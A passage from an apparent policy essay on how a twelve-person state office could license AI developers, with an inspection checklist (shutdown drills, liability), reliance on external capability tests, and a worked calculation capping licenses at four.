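| What does the group use internally? | Check what runs in the local data center | A report from an evaluator embedded at headquarters | The developer won't list its internal models |
| Can local staff shut the model down? | Run a drill | Help from the grid operator | The drill fails and the developer won't fix the cause |
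| Can it pay for harm? | Confirm the deposit and read the insurance policy | A legal opinion on the parent's guarantee | Nobody outside the subsidiary stands behind it |

The examiners can do much of the traditional work well. They are weakest at testing models for dangerous abilities, because twelve people can't build realistic tests for biology and hacking while also inspecting a data center. They would have to ask Britain's institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for help. According to CSIS, the US center has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

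A borrowed report is useful only if it covers the right version of the model and the examiners can read all of it. They need to know how long the testers had, which tools they gave the model, and which tests they skipped. A press release saying only that an institute had "evaluated" the model would create unearned confidence, as a crypto license can. If neither institute will share its report, the state could hire a private verifier at the developer's expense.

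Time sets the limit on how many developers this office can take. Twelve people working 44 weeks a year provide 528 examiner-weeks. If the office keeps a quarter of that for emergencies and training, it has 396 left. Suppose a first examination takes 60 examiner-weeks, and each existing license holder then needs 80 a year:

- 24 for two surprise inspections
- 40 for testing the safeguards every three months
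- 16 for incident reports and shutdown drills

Four license holders would use 320 weeks, leaving 76, enough for one new application. Five would need 400, but the office has only 396, so the limit should be four licenses, or one for every three examiners. These figures are guesses, and a real office should replace them after its first inspection. If the office already has four license holders, it should turn this applicant away however strong its application, and the applicant should not operate under an exemption while it waits.

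After refusing a developer's request, the state could still approve a smaller site for vetted customers. It could also let the developer open an ordinary sales office, while announcing that officials have not examined its models. Malta waited almost two years to make a similar statement about Binance.

The hardest case is an applicant that passes every other check but has not been tested for dangerous abilities, because the US government has asked developers not to share the model with foreign testers. The developer has done nothing wrong, the prime minister wants the data center, and another country has offered approval within days. The examiners should still refuse, because residents face the same risk whatever the reason the test report is missing. They can promise to reopen the application on the day the report arrives.
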